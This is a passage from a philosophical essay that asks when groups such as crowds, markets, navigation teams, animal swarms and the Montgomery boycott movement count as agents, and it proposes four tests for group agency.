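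Granovetter also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the curve widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly a hundred when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. In another example, crowds of a hundred gather at random in a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody who will start a riot, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So more than half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, and two cities whose people have the same attitudes could have very different histories of rioting.

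Friendships can also affect whether someone joins a riot. Suppose that someone with a threshold of 50% sees 48 people rioting in a crowd of 100. If that person has 20 friends there, 15 of whom are rioting, and counts each friend twice, the proportion becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in.

These models assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption by giving each person some chance of joining early, holding back or dropping out. In one of their settings, someone who is waiting for two rioters but sees only one has about a 45% chance of joining anyway. This randomness made the outcomes more predictable, because somebody usually fills the gap that would otherwise have stopped a riot. The same randomness would soon start a riot in the third crowd. A riot may therefore be better evidence of a crowd's wishes than Granovetter's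 two crowds suggest. But Macy and Evtushenko agree with him that collective behaviour can get stuck at a level that does not match what people want. Both papers study artificial crowds, so they can show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

### How mild preferences can divide a town

Schelling modelled how people choose where to live. In one version, he scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 208 squares. Each counter has at most eight neighbours, which are the counters on the squares around it. A counter stays where it is if at least half of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would. Each move can push other counters below half, by taking away a neighbour of their own colour or adding one of the other, so the moves continue until no counter is below half.

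At the start, 43 counters were discontented, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours shared its colour. After the moves, over 80% did. A different order of moves from the same starting positions separated the colours even more. The average counter's neighbourhood, including the counter itself, was then 90% its own colour, and two-thirds of the counters had no neighbours of the other colour. The same thing happened with 70 people in a line, where 81.5% of neighbours ended up alike although nobody had asked for more than half.

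The amount of segregation depends on the strength of the preference. When the rule required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to share its colour, there was little segregation. It rose rapidly as the required share increased from about 35% to 50%.

Different preferences can also lead to similar patterns. Schelling tried a rule under which each counter needed three neighbours of its own colour, however many of the other colour were nearby. Just over 75% of neighbours still ended up alike. Someone who saw only the finished board could not tell whether Schelling had moved the counters to keep them from being outnumbered or just to give them some neighbours of their own colour.

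Schelling's model doesn't show that real segregation is unintended. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and he did not claim that individual choices matter more than these. *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model but says that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. If officials and landlords agreed to keep black families out of a district, they intended the result. Segregation can look the same on a map whether or not anyone intended it, so we need other evidence, such as laws, contracts and records of who refused to sell to whom.

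### Eight versions of the same music chart

Schelling assigned his counters their preferences. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) studied a similar process in real people. The researchers built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. About a fifth of the visitors chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads.

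Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 choosing independently. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Visitors who saw the list had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song, but only about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle (Salganik and Watts, 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*).

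The researchers measured how unequal success was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight with the list. It was 0.19 among the people who chose independently in the second experiment.

Different songs also did well in different worlds. Songs that were popular among the independent visitors rarely did very badly, and those they disliked rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. A likely explanation is that a few early downloads made some songs more visible, which led to further downloads. Differences in taste can't easily explain the results, because the researchers had assigned people to the worlds at random. Salganik and colleagues wrote that markets "do not simply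 aggregate pre-existing individual preferences".

Preferences still had some influence. Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 people who were generally older and came from more countries. Success was about as unequal as before, but some of the songs that did well were different. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment. In the older group's two worlds, it came fifth and sixth.

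The download counts gave each visitor useful information, since other people had presumably chosen the songs for a reason. But if a visitor plays only the top song and downloads it, that download is no evidence of how the song compares with the other 47. As more people rely on the chart, it becomes a worse measure of what people would have chosen for themselves.

### Huebner's second principle

The website's chart could become unequal without any visitor wanting that, and Schelling's board became divided even though no counter's rule called for a divided board. Under Huebner's second principle, groups like these do not have collective minds. The principle, as quoted in Deborah Tollefsen's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, applies where "collective behavior bubbles up from simple rules governing the behavior of individuals".

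Termites are the standard example. Their mounds can be several metres high, with networks of tunnels and chambers that regulate temperature and humidity. Heylighen describes in *Stigmergy* how termites can build them without a blueprint or an overseer. A termite picks up a grain of soil and drops it where similar grains have already accumulated. Once a small heap exists, it attracts more grains than the bare ground around it and so grows faster. Huebner thinks we can explain the nest by the rules each termite follows and the way their effects combine, without supposing that the colony represents the nest it is building.

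The principle is even more convincing for a traffic jam, which needs only drivers who brake to avoid hitting the car in front. *Seeing the Swarm* compares jams and termite colonies to living things because both can persist regardless of what their parts think. But nothing in a jam represents the jam's survival as a goal, so the jam doesn't fail at anything when it clears.

Huebner's principle is better read as a test of whether the individual rules, and the way they combine, explain the group's behaviour without any representation that guides the group as a whole. He can't mean that nothing made of parts following simple rules has a mind, because that would exclude brains. He expects a full explanation of a mind to end with parts so simple that switches could do their jobs. Nor does the principle rule out a mind in every insect colony, since Huebner considers a honeybee colony a minimal mind.

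On this reading, the principle applies easily to Granovetter's crowd, because each person reacts to the number of rioters but nothing represents the size the riot should reach. The music experiment is slightly harder, because the download counts represent something about the group and influence what people do next. But they represent only what people have already downloaded, not a result the group is trying to achieve.

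### What the market did to Morton Thiokol

A trader's reasoning can be much more complicated than a termite's rule, so Huebner's second principle does not obviously apply to financial markets. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch. Traders quickly sold shares in four companies that had helped build or launch it. Three of the share prices steadied during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. Thiokol had made the shuttle's booster rockets, and months later a presidential commission traced the disaster to a failed seal in one of them.

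In *The Wisdom of Crowds*, James Surowiecki argues that large groups are often better than a few experts at solving problems and predicting the future. According to Tollefsen's review, he says the stock market judged that Thiokol was responsible for the Challenger disaster. Huebner replies that the market only pooled the judgments of individual traders. Tollefsen places this example under Huebner's third principle, which also excludes a court whose judges could each decide the case alone. Traders can form their own opinions about who was to blame, and combining those opinions doesn't require the market to have an opinion of its own.

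Huebner seems right that the traders' judgments are enough, but "pooled" may suggest that most of the sellers had an opinion about Thiokol. Suppose ten people knew about a weakness in the seals and sold a lot of shares, and hundreds of others sold because the price was falling. The price would reflect the judgment of ten people, amplified by others who didn't know what had gone wrong. To explain the fall, we would need to know how the traders reacted to one another as well as what each believed about the shuttle.

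Surowiecki's interpretation would be more plausible if the market had combined different pieces of information. Suppose one trader had heard that the seals stiffened in the cold, another knew that the launch site had been freezing, and a third had noticed smoke near a booster. If each became slightly more doubtful about Thiokol and sold a few shares, their combined sales might have pushed the price down further than any of them thought justified, as if somebody had put the clues together. Huebner's third principle might not exclude this case, since the market's calculation could be more sophisticated than any trader's.

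Even then, the market would be more like a thermometer, which only registers the temperature, than a thermostat, which also controls it. Thiokol's share price might represent the company's prospects, and a bank could use it to decide whether to lend Thiokol money, but the market itself would have no goal that this representation helped it pursue. If the fall in price had not harmed Thiokol, no part of the market would have looked for another way to punish it.

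One correct result is also weak evidence that markets are accurate. Picking one of the four companies at random would have given a one in four chance of choosing Thiokol.

### Whether a trend could be an agent

Denying that trends are ever agents may still seem hasty. Some trends are predictable, some solve problems that no individual was trying to solve, and some limit what their members can do. People often treat these features as signs that a company is an agent.

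Predictability is the weakest of these reasons, because we can also predict tides and eclipses. The test in the theory behind the intentional stance is whether ascribing beliefs and desires lets us make many useful predictions. That method predicts the behavior of Granovetter's crowds badly. If we ascribed to each crowd a desire to riot that matched its average threshold, we would wrongly expect the first two crowds to behave almost identically. To predict what they do, we need the individual thresholds and the equation. Similarly, Salganik and Watts could predict that displaying download counts would make success more unequal, but they based this on how people influence one another, not on any desire ascribed to the market.

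Tollefsen thinks philosophers underestimate the intentional stance. She argues that besides using beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do next, we build up a connected account of the person's reasons and hold the person responsible for them. She suspects this would fail for a group with no unified point of view. This seems right about the music charts. We could ask why a song did better in one world than in another, but once we had described what the visitors heard, saw and chose, there would be no further reason that belonged to the chart.

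Problem-solving is a better reason. *Collective intelligence* adopts William James's definition of intelligence as a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means, and applies it to groups of cells and animals as well as to individuals. Schelling's board may appear to have this ability. Whatever the starting positions and the order of the moves, the counters usually reach an arrangement in which each has enough neighbours of its own kind. When at least half must be of its own kind, that arrangement tends to be segregated.

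But segregation is not a goal of the board. Schelling points out that the counters could form blocks of four, alternating in colour like the squares of a chessboard. A typical counter would have four neighbours of each colour. If the counters started in this arrangement on a board with an even number of rows and columns, all of them would be content and none would move. A system whose goal was segregation would have separated the colours even though every counter was content.

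Each counter responds only to its own neighbourhood. If one discontented counter could find no suitable empty square, a contented counter would not move to make room for it, even if the move would leave the contented counter just as content. So 138 individual goals explain what happens, and it adds nothing to say, as a defender of collective agency might, that the board's goal is for every counter to be content. This does not rule out agency in every leaderless group, as some swarms seem to adjust their behaviour to achieve a result for the whole group.

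Trends can also limit the choices of the people who produce them. Schelling observed that in American cities it was nearly impossible to find a racially mixed area that would stay mixed long enough for someone to pay off a house there. A family that wanted to live in a mixed area might have had to choose between one that was almost entirely white and one that was almost entirely black. Their choice would have added to the segregation that had limited their options.

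If a social pattern limits people's options, that shows it has effects, but not that it is an agent. A mountain range limits people's options too. An employer's rules also do this, but if staff ignore a safety rule, the company may retrain them or rewrite the rule because it still wants to prevent accidents. If families began moving into each other's districts, some of their neighbours might leave, but the housing pattern would have no goal that led it to respond.

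Displayed popularity can have large effects. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, the researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular gradually became so, although the reversal did not last for the market as a whole. The songs themselves had not changed, so the display must have made a difference. It worked by influencing individuals, but its effect was still real.

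Facts about individuals can still be useful for predicting trends. Given everyone's threshold and the rule for joining, one can predict exactly how many people will riot in each of Granovetter's original crowds. The average threshold is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the crowd lacks a person the riot needs in order to spread. In the music experiment, even a perfect survey of the visitors' tastes would have left out who arrived first and which songs they happened to play.

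## Telling a group agent from a pattern

Schelling knew the rule each counter on his board followed because he had chosen it. Nobody has a list of the rules that members of a real party, swarm or company follow, so an observer has to work out from the group's behaviour whether it has a goal of its own.

### Four tests

William James, who defined intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, compared Romeo with iron filings. With nothing in the way, the filings fly straight to a magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. Their behaviour differs only when something blocks the direct route. If a card covers the magnet, the filings just press against it, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs over it or finds a way round.

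List and Pettit's definition of an agent suggests three more questions to go with James's:

- **New means:** If something blocks the group's usual way of reaching a result, does it reach the same result in another way?
- **Correction:** When the group makes a mistake, does it notice and put the mistake right?
- **Turnover:** Does the group keep pursuing the result when its members change?
- **Guidance:** Does anything in the group represent its surroundings and guide what the whole group does?

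Each test is too easy to pass on its own. A dammed river may reach the sea by another route. A traffic jam can continue after all its original cars have left. The download counts on Salganik's website represented something, but not a goal of the group. Even correcting mistakes can be fairly mechanical. Theiner's *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition* describes how termites move soil so that their mound catches less wind when too much air flows through it, and more when oxygen runs low.

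The tests are more convincing in combination. In a group agent, the representation should guide the correction, and the correction should serve a goal that outlasts particular members. But the stove firm might pass every test while its director does all the thinking, a case Huebner's first principle excludes. We would learn much more about whether this is happening by replacing the director than by replacing the packer.

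In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit uses "kinematics" to mean a group's settled way of updating its attitudes. If a group has a kinematics, there is a fact, though perhaps a vague one, about what it would do in situations that have not arisen. Pettit allows that a company may collapse before it has time to adjust, and that its procedures cover only a certain range of situations. The tests are therefore about what would happen, and the best evidence comes from occasions when something went wrong.

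### Whether the intentional stance can tell the difference

A quicker test, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is whether we can predict a group's behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Tollefsen argued in 2002 that some organisations pass. Huebner accepts that any group with a mind must pass, but he thinks groups without minds can pass too. For example, someone who decided on the day of the Challenger disaster that the market blamed Thiokol might have predicted the share price quite well. Huebner therefore wants to know what inside a group makes the predictions accurate.

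Tollefsen expects the stance to fail for groups without a unified point of view. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she replies that a single ascription does not test the stance fairly. She argues that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is no more counts as using the stance than swinging a club counts as playing golf. *Interpreting Organizations*, her earlier defence of the idea, describes a point of view as something an agent deliberates from and to which authority and responsibility attach. She thinks organisations have one.

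If two traders give contradictory accounts of why Thiokol's shares fell, neither has to do anything about it. But when two directors give contradictory accounts of why their company closed a factory, the company has a problem, and somebody will probably have to decide which account it stands by. This is a real difference between a market and a company, and one can find it without knowing anything about cognitive architecture.

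But Tollefsen's method can include groups that aren't agents and miss some that may be. A skilled press office can supply a coherent story for a company whose departments all do as they please. A beehive can't answer questions, although it may pass all four tests. Tollefsen notes that a strict version of the method, based on Donald Davidson's work on language, might exclude all animals. Her approach seems best suited to finding groups that can answer for what they do, which is a narrower class than agents.

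Bill Wringe (2015), in another review of Huebner's book, questions whether explanation should be the test. Huebner denies that the Manhattan Project had a collective mind, partly because it served J. Robert Oppenheimer's goals. Wringe answers that people who had to deal with the project's laboratory at Oak Ridge might still have had good reason to treat it as an agent. On the view he has in mind, we ascribe beliefs and desires to others to interact with them, not only to explain them.

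That may be how the practice works, but people who deal with an organisation also need to know what produces its behaviour. A steel supplier can treat the stove firm as an agent for years even if the director decides everything. If she dies, the supplier will want to know whether the promises were the firm's or only hers.

### What Huebner looks for inside a group

Huebner's view of minds as systems of connected, specialised parts leads him to three criteria that a group with a mind must meet:

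- **Specialised subsystems:** The group contains different parts, each of which performs a particular computational task. A part may be a person, several people, or people with their equipment.
- **Interfaces:** Neighbouring parts pass on their results, so that the group can combine them into larger representations.
- **A trading language:** The parts share a medium in which they can combine results without needing to know how the others reached them.

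A team investigating a crime scene illustrates all three. A fingerprint examiner and a pathologist do different work, and neither could easily do the other's. They pass on their findings, perhaps a name and an estimated time of death, and the team combines them into an account of the crime. Huebner considers such teams candidates for fairly rich group minds. He says the same of the large collaborations in high-energy physics, which have ways of guarding against errors in their results. He expects few groups to meet the criteria.

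He also doubts that a physics collaboration knows what it publishes, because there may be nobody involved who can justify the whole result. Tollefsen suggests that the group could know the result if a reliable process produced it. The collaboration could be an agent on either view, since Pettit's robot counts as an agent and can't justify anything.

### How a navigation team finds its ship

Hutchins's navigation team fits the three criteria closely. It worked on the USS Palau, a helicopter transport ship. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people, who usually repeated the following cycle every three minutes when the ship was near land:

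1. A member of the team announces over the intercom that it is time to take a reading.
2. Two people, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them through an alidade, a telescopic device that shows a landmark's direction. This direction is called its bearing.
3. They report each bearing as a three-digit number.
4. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
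5. The plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each bearing.
6. The three lines form a small triangle, which shows where the ship is.

Other members measure the water's depth and compare the position with readings from radar and other instruments. The navigator and an assistant supervise and give orders to the helmsman.

The bearing takers, the recorder and the plotter are specialised subsystems. The intercom and the log connect them, and the three-digit numbers are their trading language. The plotter can use a bearing without having seen the landmark, and a bearing taker can report one without thinking about the chart.

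The third line is there to expose mistakes. Two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, so two bearings would give a position even if one were badly wrong. With three, a wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger. If a landmark is three nautical miles away, a bearing that is one degree out moves its line sideways by about 97 metres, while one that is ten degrees out moves it by about 980 metres, which would be hard to miss.

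The teams needed this protection. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed navigation teams on several ships and found that they made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected nearly all of them. You could not have told from the final positions how many errors there had been.

A Navy sailor usually started with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and moved on to those that used other people's results. Whoever received a number had therefore often done the job that produced it, and could guess what had gone wrong if it looked wrong. Some ships also had an evaluator, who did none of the calculations and only watched for mistakes. The same career path let the team replace its members often, because someone was always learning the next job.

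### When the equipment failed

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes an even better test. As the Palau was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown put its gyrocompass out of action. The bearing takers could now measure a landmark's direction only relative to the front of the ship. To draw a line on the chart, the team had to calculate:

*true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing*

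Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north. If the heading is 40°, the corrections are 2° and 14°, and the landmark is 120° clockwise from the bow, the true bearing is the sum, 176°. Doing the sum separately for three landmarks takes nine additions. But the heading and the two corrections are the same for every landmark, so a team that adds them up once needs only five.

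After some chaotic attempts, the team settled into a new and stable way of dividing the work, much like one a good designer might have chosen. Some of this came from conscious thought, but the division of mental labour arose largely as each person adapted to what the others were giving them. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

"Discovered" may be too strong, since people can fall into a convenient arrangement without anyone or anything having discovered it. Still, the case comes close to meeting the first test. When something blocked the team's usual method, the team went on finding the ship's position by another method that no member had fully planned. An individualist can explain why they kept trying, since every member wanted to find the position, but explaining the new form of the work requires looking at how their jobs affected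 one another.

### Whom the chart represents anything to

Blomberg's point about the plotter, who reads the chart, challenges Huebner. Huebner accepts that the lines must represent the ship's position for the team if the team is to be a cognitive system.

Huebner replies that the chart's meaning comes partly from shared standards for drawing and using its lines, without which the plotter couldn't read them. Similarly, activity in part of the visual cortex may represent a vertical line because of how later stages of the visual system are supposed to use it, even though no little person inside the head reads it.

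Blomberg finds this convincing but incomplete. A plotter also understands that a position can be right or wrong, and for the team to represent the position in the same sense, it too would have to be sensitive to standards of correctness. Blomberg suggests looking for this in the team's dealings with other agents, rather than in the flow of numbers inside it. For example, if an officer challenged a position, we could ask whether the team would defend, check or withdraw it.

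The enlarged triangle is some evidence that the team is sensitive to error, though this sensitivity depends on a plotter who knows what the triangle means. Agency may not require such understanding anyway, because Pettit's robot doesn't understand the standards its representations have to meet. A more serious obstacle is that the team does little with its results beyond taking more bearings and informing the people who decide where the ship goes. The crew as a whole is a better candidate for an agent because it both finds the position and steers, though a few people in command may choose the destination.

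### Many agents of one event

Ludwig thinks that none of this gives us a reason to add the team to the list of thinkers. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, he starts from the grammar of sentences such as "We lifted a piano", which he analyses in two ways:

- **Distributive:** For each *x* of us, there is an event *e* such that *x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is the lifting of a piano.
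- **Collective:** There is an event *e* such that each *x* of us is an agent of *e*, and *e* is the lifting of a piano.

The two readings differ only in the order of "each of us" and "there is an event". On the collective reading, there is a single lifting of the piano and several people contribute to it, but the sentence doesn't refer to a further agent. Ludwig says the same of "We solved the crossword" and would presumably say it of "We found the ship's position".

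He also rejects the argument that a group must think because an individual who solved the same problem would have to. If one person had lifted the piano, that person would have been the only agent of the lifting, but it doesn't follow that several people who lift it together are a single agent. The argument is no stronger when no member could have succeeded alone. Ludwig imagines three people who each devote a lifetime to a problem, one after another, until the last one solves it. They solve it together, but they can hardly form a group mind, since they are never alive at the same time.

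These are good objections to inferring a group mind from a group's success. They apply less directly to the four tests, which concern how a group would respond if circumstances were different. Ludwig's three thinkers have no procedure for replacing one of them who gave up, whereas a research institute with the same project might advertise the post.

Ludwig has a stricter standard for solving a problem. Walkers may wear a very efficient network of paths across a campus, but he denies that they have solved anything, because nobody represented the problem or tried to solve it. Similarly, he says, someone who stumbles on buried treasure during a walk hasn't solved the problem of how to pay the mortgage.

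Whether a group counts as an agent can depend on this standard, as a guessing game shows. Researchers divided 106 people into 18 groups. In each game, a computer picked a number from 51 to 100, and each person in a group entered a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the group's total match the computer's number. The group then learned either how far off its total was or only whether it was too high or too low. If ten players are 20 short and each adds 20, they overshoot by 180, so it helps if some players keep their numbers the same while others adjust. Over repeated games, players settled into these roles and the groups improved.

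Ludwig concludes that each player learned how to contribute better. If the players improved without trying to, he would say that they got better but did not learn. That fits the ordinary meaning of "learn", but agency in List and Pettit's sense doesn't depend on whether that word applies. A group that reliably gets better at pursuing a goal is doing part of what an agent does, even if no one planned the improvement.

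Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) used a similar game, with language models as the players, to measure group structure directly. One measure was synergy, the information that several parts provide jointly but none provides alone. If two switches control a staircase light, you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the light is on. Groups without special instructions showed synergy over time but little coordination. When the players had distinct personas and instructions to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary. Such measures can show that a group is more than a collection of separate individuals, but they can't show that it is an agent, since the staircase light has synergy too.

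### Fish, bees and ants

Animal groups are useful cases because many have no commander and their members probably have no idea of a group plan. Golden shiners, small freshwater fish, prefer shade. Torney, who helped test them, describes projecting moving patterns of light onto the floor of a tank and varying the size of the shoal. A single fish did barely better than chance at staying in the dark areas. Larger shoals did much better, and according to the University of Bristol's *The effective collective*, performance was still rising at 256 fish.

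This happens because each fish swims more slowly where it is dark and stays close to its neighbours. Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) explains that when one side of a shoal reaches shade, that side slows down and the rest of the shoal swings round towards it. The slower fish also bunch together, which attracts others. The shoal can therefore move towards shade without any fish needing to compare the light in two places.

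The shiners are the clearest counterexample so far to the idea that a group's abilities always come mostly from its members. By contrast, Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, found that rummy-nose tetras were better than shiners at following a gradient of light, because a single tetra can sense the gradient by itself. Two shoals can therefore look alike even though only one owes its success mostly to its members' individual abilities.

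Following shade isn't enough for agency, though. The shoal adjusts to one changing feature of its surroundings, rather like Pettit's sunflower. The differences in speed across the shoal carry information about where the shade is, but they disappear as soon as the light is even, so the shoal retains no information it could use to look for shade it has lost.

A group can even carry traces of its past without using them. In *Collective cognition in animal groups*, Couzin describes a computer model in which animals following the same rules can circle in a ring or stream in one direction, depending on how the group was arranged earlier. No individual remembers the earlier arrangement. Couzin calls the group's dependence on its past a form of "collective memory", but in the model it doesn't help the group achieve anything.

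When a honeybee swarm needs a home, several hundred scouts search the area. A scout that finds a good site returns and dances. The angle of the dance shows the direction of the site, and better sites get longer dances. Other scouts visit the site and, if they also find it good, dance for it too. When support for one site passes a threshold, the swarm moves. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman (2001) offered swarms five nest boxes, one good and four mediocre, and the swarms chose the good one in four out of five trials. Swarms picking at random would do that well less than 1% of the time.

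Theiner relates this success to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes between two options. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of eleven about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If everyone copies the first voter, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however large the group. The bees rely on one another to decide which sites to inspect, but each scout judges the site for itself. Many visitors to the music website, by contrast, could see how popular a song was when they judged it.

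Huebner calls a honeybee colony only a minimal mind because a dance both represents where a site is and sends bees there, with no separate beliefs and desires behind it. Pettit accepts ant colonies and beehives as agents because they keep themselves going through changes in nest sites, food and enemies, but he calls them "organic" agents to distinguish them from human groups.

Ant colonies can also avoid mistakes that their members make. In experiments published in 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt offered rock ants two nests, each better than the other in one respect. When they added a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two, single ants changed their preference between the original pair, but colonies did not. In their 2012 study, ants chose from either two nests or eight, half of them good and half bad. Single ants chose much worse when there were eight, but colonies still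 chose well.

The likely reason for the colony's consistency is that few ants compare the options. Most visit only one or two nests and decide whether to recruit others, and the colony compares the nests through competition between recruiters. This is the reverse of the contract case, in which consistent judges produced an inconsistent court.

### How a boycott acquired an agent

Pettit doubts that people could form a group agent as insects do. He thinks members must knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, even if they have no acceptable alternative, because we regard what we do for a group as our own action and not as a reflex. This is a good reason to hold members responsible, but a weaker reason to think that habits could never produce an agent. The navigation team's new division of labour, for example, came partly from adjustments that nobody had thought about. But unplanned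 behaviour usually needs some deliberate organisation before it can pass all four tests, as it did in Montgomery, Alabama.

In 1955, bus drivers in Montgomery, Alabama, could order black passengers to give up their seats to white ones. Several women refused that year, including fifteen-year-old Claudette Colvin in March and Rosa Parks on 1 December. Different people refused on different days, so the refusals formed an aggregate pattern. After Parks's arrest, the Women's Political Council distributed tens of thousands of leaflets asking people to stay off the buses on Monday 5 December. Most black passengers did, acting jointly on a plan that covered one day.

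That afternoon, local leaders founded the Montgomery Improvement Association and elected Martin Luther King Jr. as its president. In the evening, a crowd of thousands voted to continue the boycott. There was now a body that could make plans, raise money and negotiate, and its later history supplies evidence for most of the tests:

- **New means:** Black taxi drivers at first carried people for the price of a bus ticket. When the city insisted on a higher minimum fare, the association organised a car pool of about 300 cars. When a court banned the car pool in November 1956, people walked and shared lifts.
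- **Correction:** In January 1956, the city announced that it had reached a settlement with a group of black ministers. They did not represent the association, whose leaders spent the night spreading the word that the boycott was still on. The buses stayed almost empty.
- **Revising an aim:** The association first asked for politer drivers, fairer seating within a segregated bus, and black drivers on some routes. After negotiations failed, it backed a lawsuit against bus segregation itself, which succeeded. The boycott ended in December 1956 after 381 days.

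The false settlement also shows why spokespeople matter. Pettit says that when an authorised spokesperson states a view, it becomes the group's view, within limits, because the members have agreed to act accordingly. The spokesperson isn't reporting a view that the group already has, as a journalist might. The ministers could say that the dispute was over, but nobody had agreed to treat their word as the boycotters' own.

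Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how a collection of people could take that step unless it were already an agent. The Montgomery case suggests that individuals can each decide to follow a body that did not exist that morning, provided that somebody proposes it and they can see others accepting. The people in Montgomery also had help from churches and the Women's Political Council, which were already organised.

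The best candidate for an agent is the association rather than everyone who stayed off the buses, because some of those people may just have been afraid to be seen riding. The evidence on turnover is weaker than the rest. The boycott continued after a grand jury indicted dozens of its leaders in February 1956, but most of them kept their posts. The association carried on under Ralph Abernathy after King left for Atlanta in 1960, but by then it had won the dispute over the buses.

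### Applying the tests

Companies often already have what the association had to build in an afternoon, but an organisation chart doesn't guarantee that they pass the test. *Organizations as Actors* (2020) lists problems to expect in large organisations, including conflicting priorities and employees who pursue their own interests instead of the ones they are supposed to serve. If a company's sales reports are false because managers reward good news, the company may have many representations but correct very few mistakes. The table therefore assumes a company like the stove firm, where people compare results with the plan at a monthly meeting and can change the plan.

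A similar qualification applies to the market. If a government bans one kind of trade, traders may find another, and if a price is too low, a trader may buy and push it up, but they do this only to make money.

| Group | New means when blocked | Corrects mistakes | Goal survives turnover | Representation guides the whole | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | Traders find them for their own ends | Prices may correct, through traders seeking profit | The pattern survives, but there is no group goal | Prices inform traders but serve no group goal | Aggregate pattern |
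| Honeybee swarm | Yes, within a narrow range, such as choosing among different nest sites | Often, because scouts check sites for themselves | Yes, since the colony outlives its workers | Yes, in a simple form, through the dances | Minimal agent |
| Navigation team | Yes, as when the gyrocompass failed | Yes, nearly always | Yes, through training and regular replacement | Yes, but others do most of the acting | Cognitive part of a larger organisation |
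| Montgomery movement | Yes, from taxis to car pool to walking | Yes, as with the false settlement | Partly tested | Yes, through the association's decisions and statements | Joint action by many people, led by a group agent |
| Company with working procedures for revising its plans | Yes, as when the stove firm saves on handles to pay for steel | Yes, if accurate reports reach people who can act on them | Yes, if the procedures outlast the people at the top | Yes, through budgets, forecasts and plans | Group agent |
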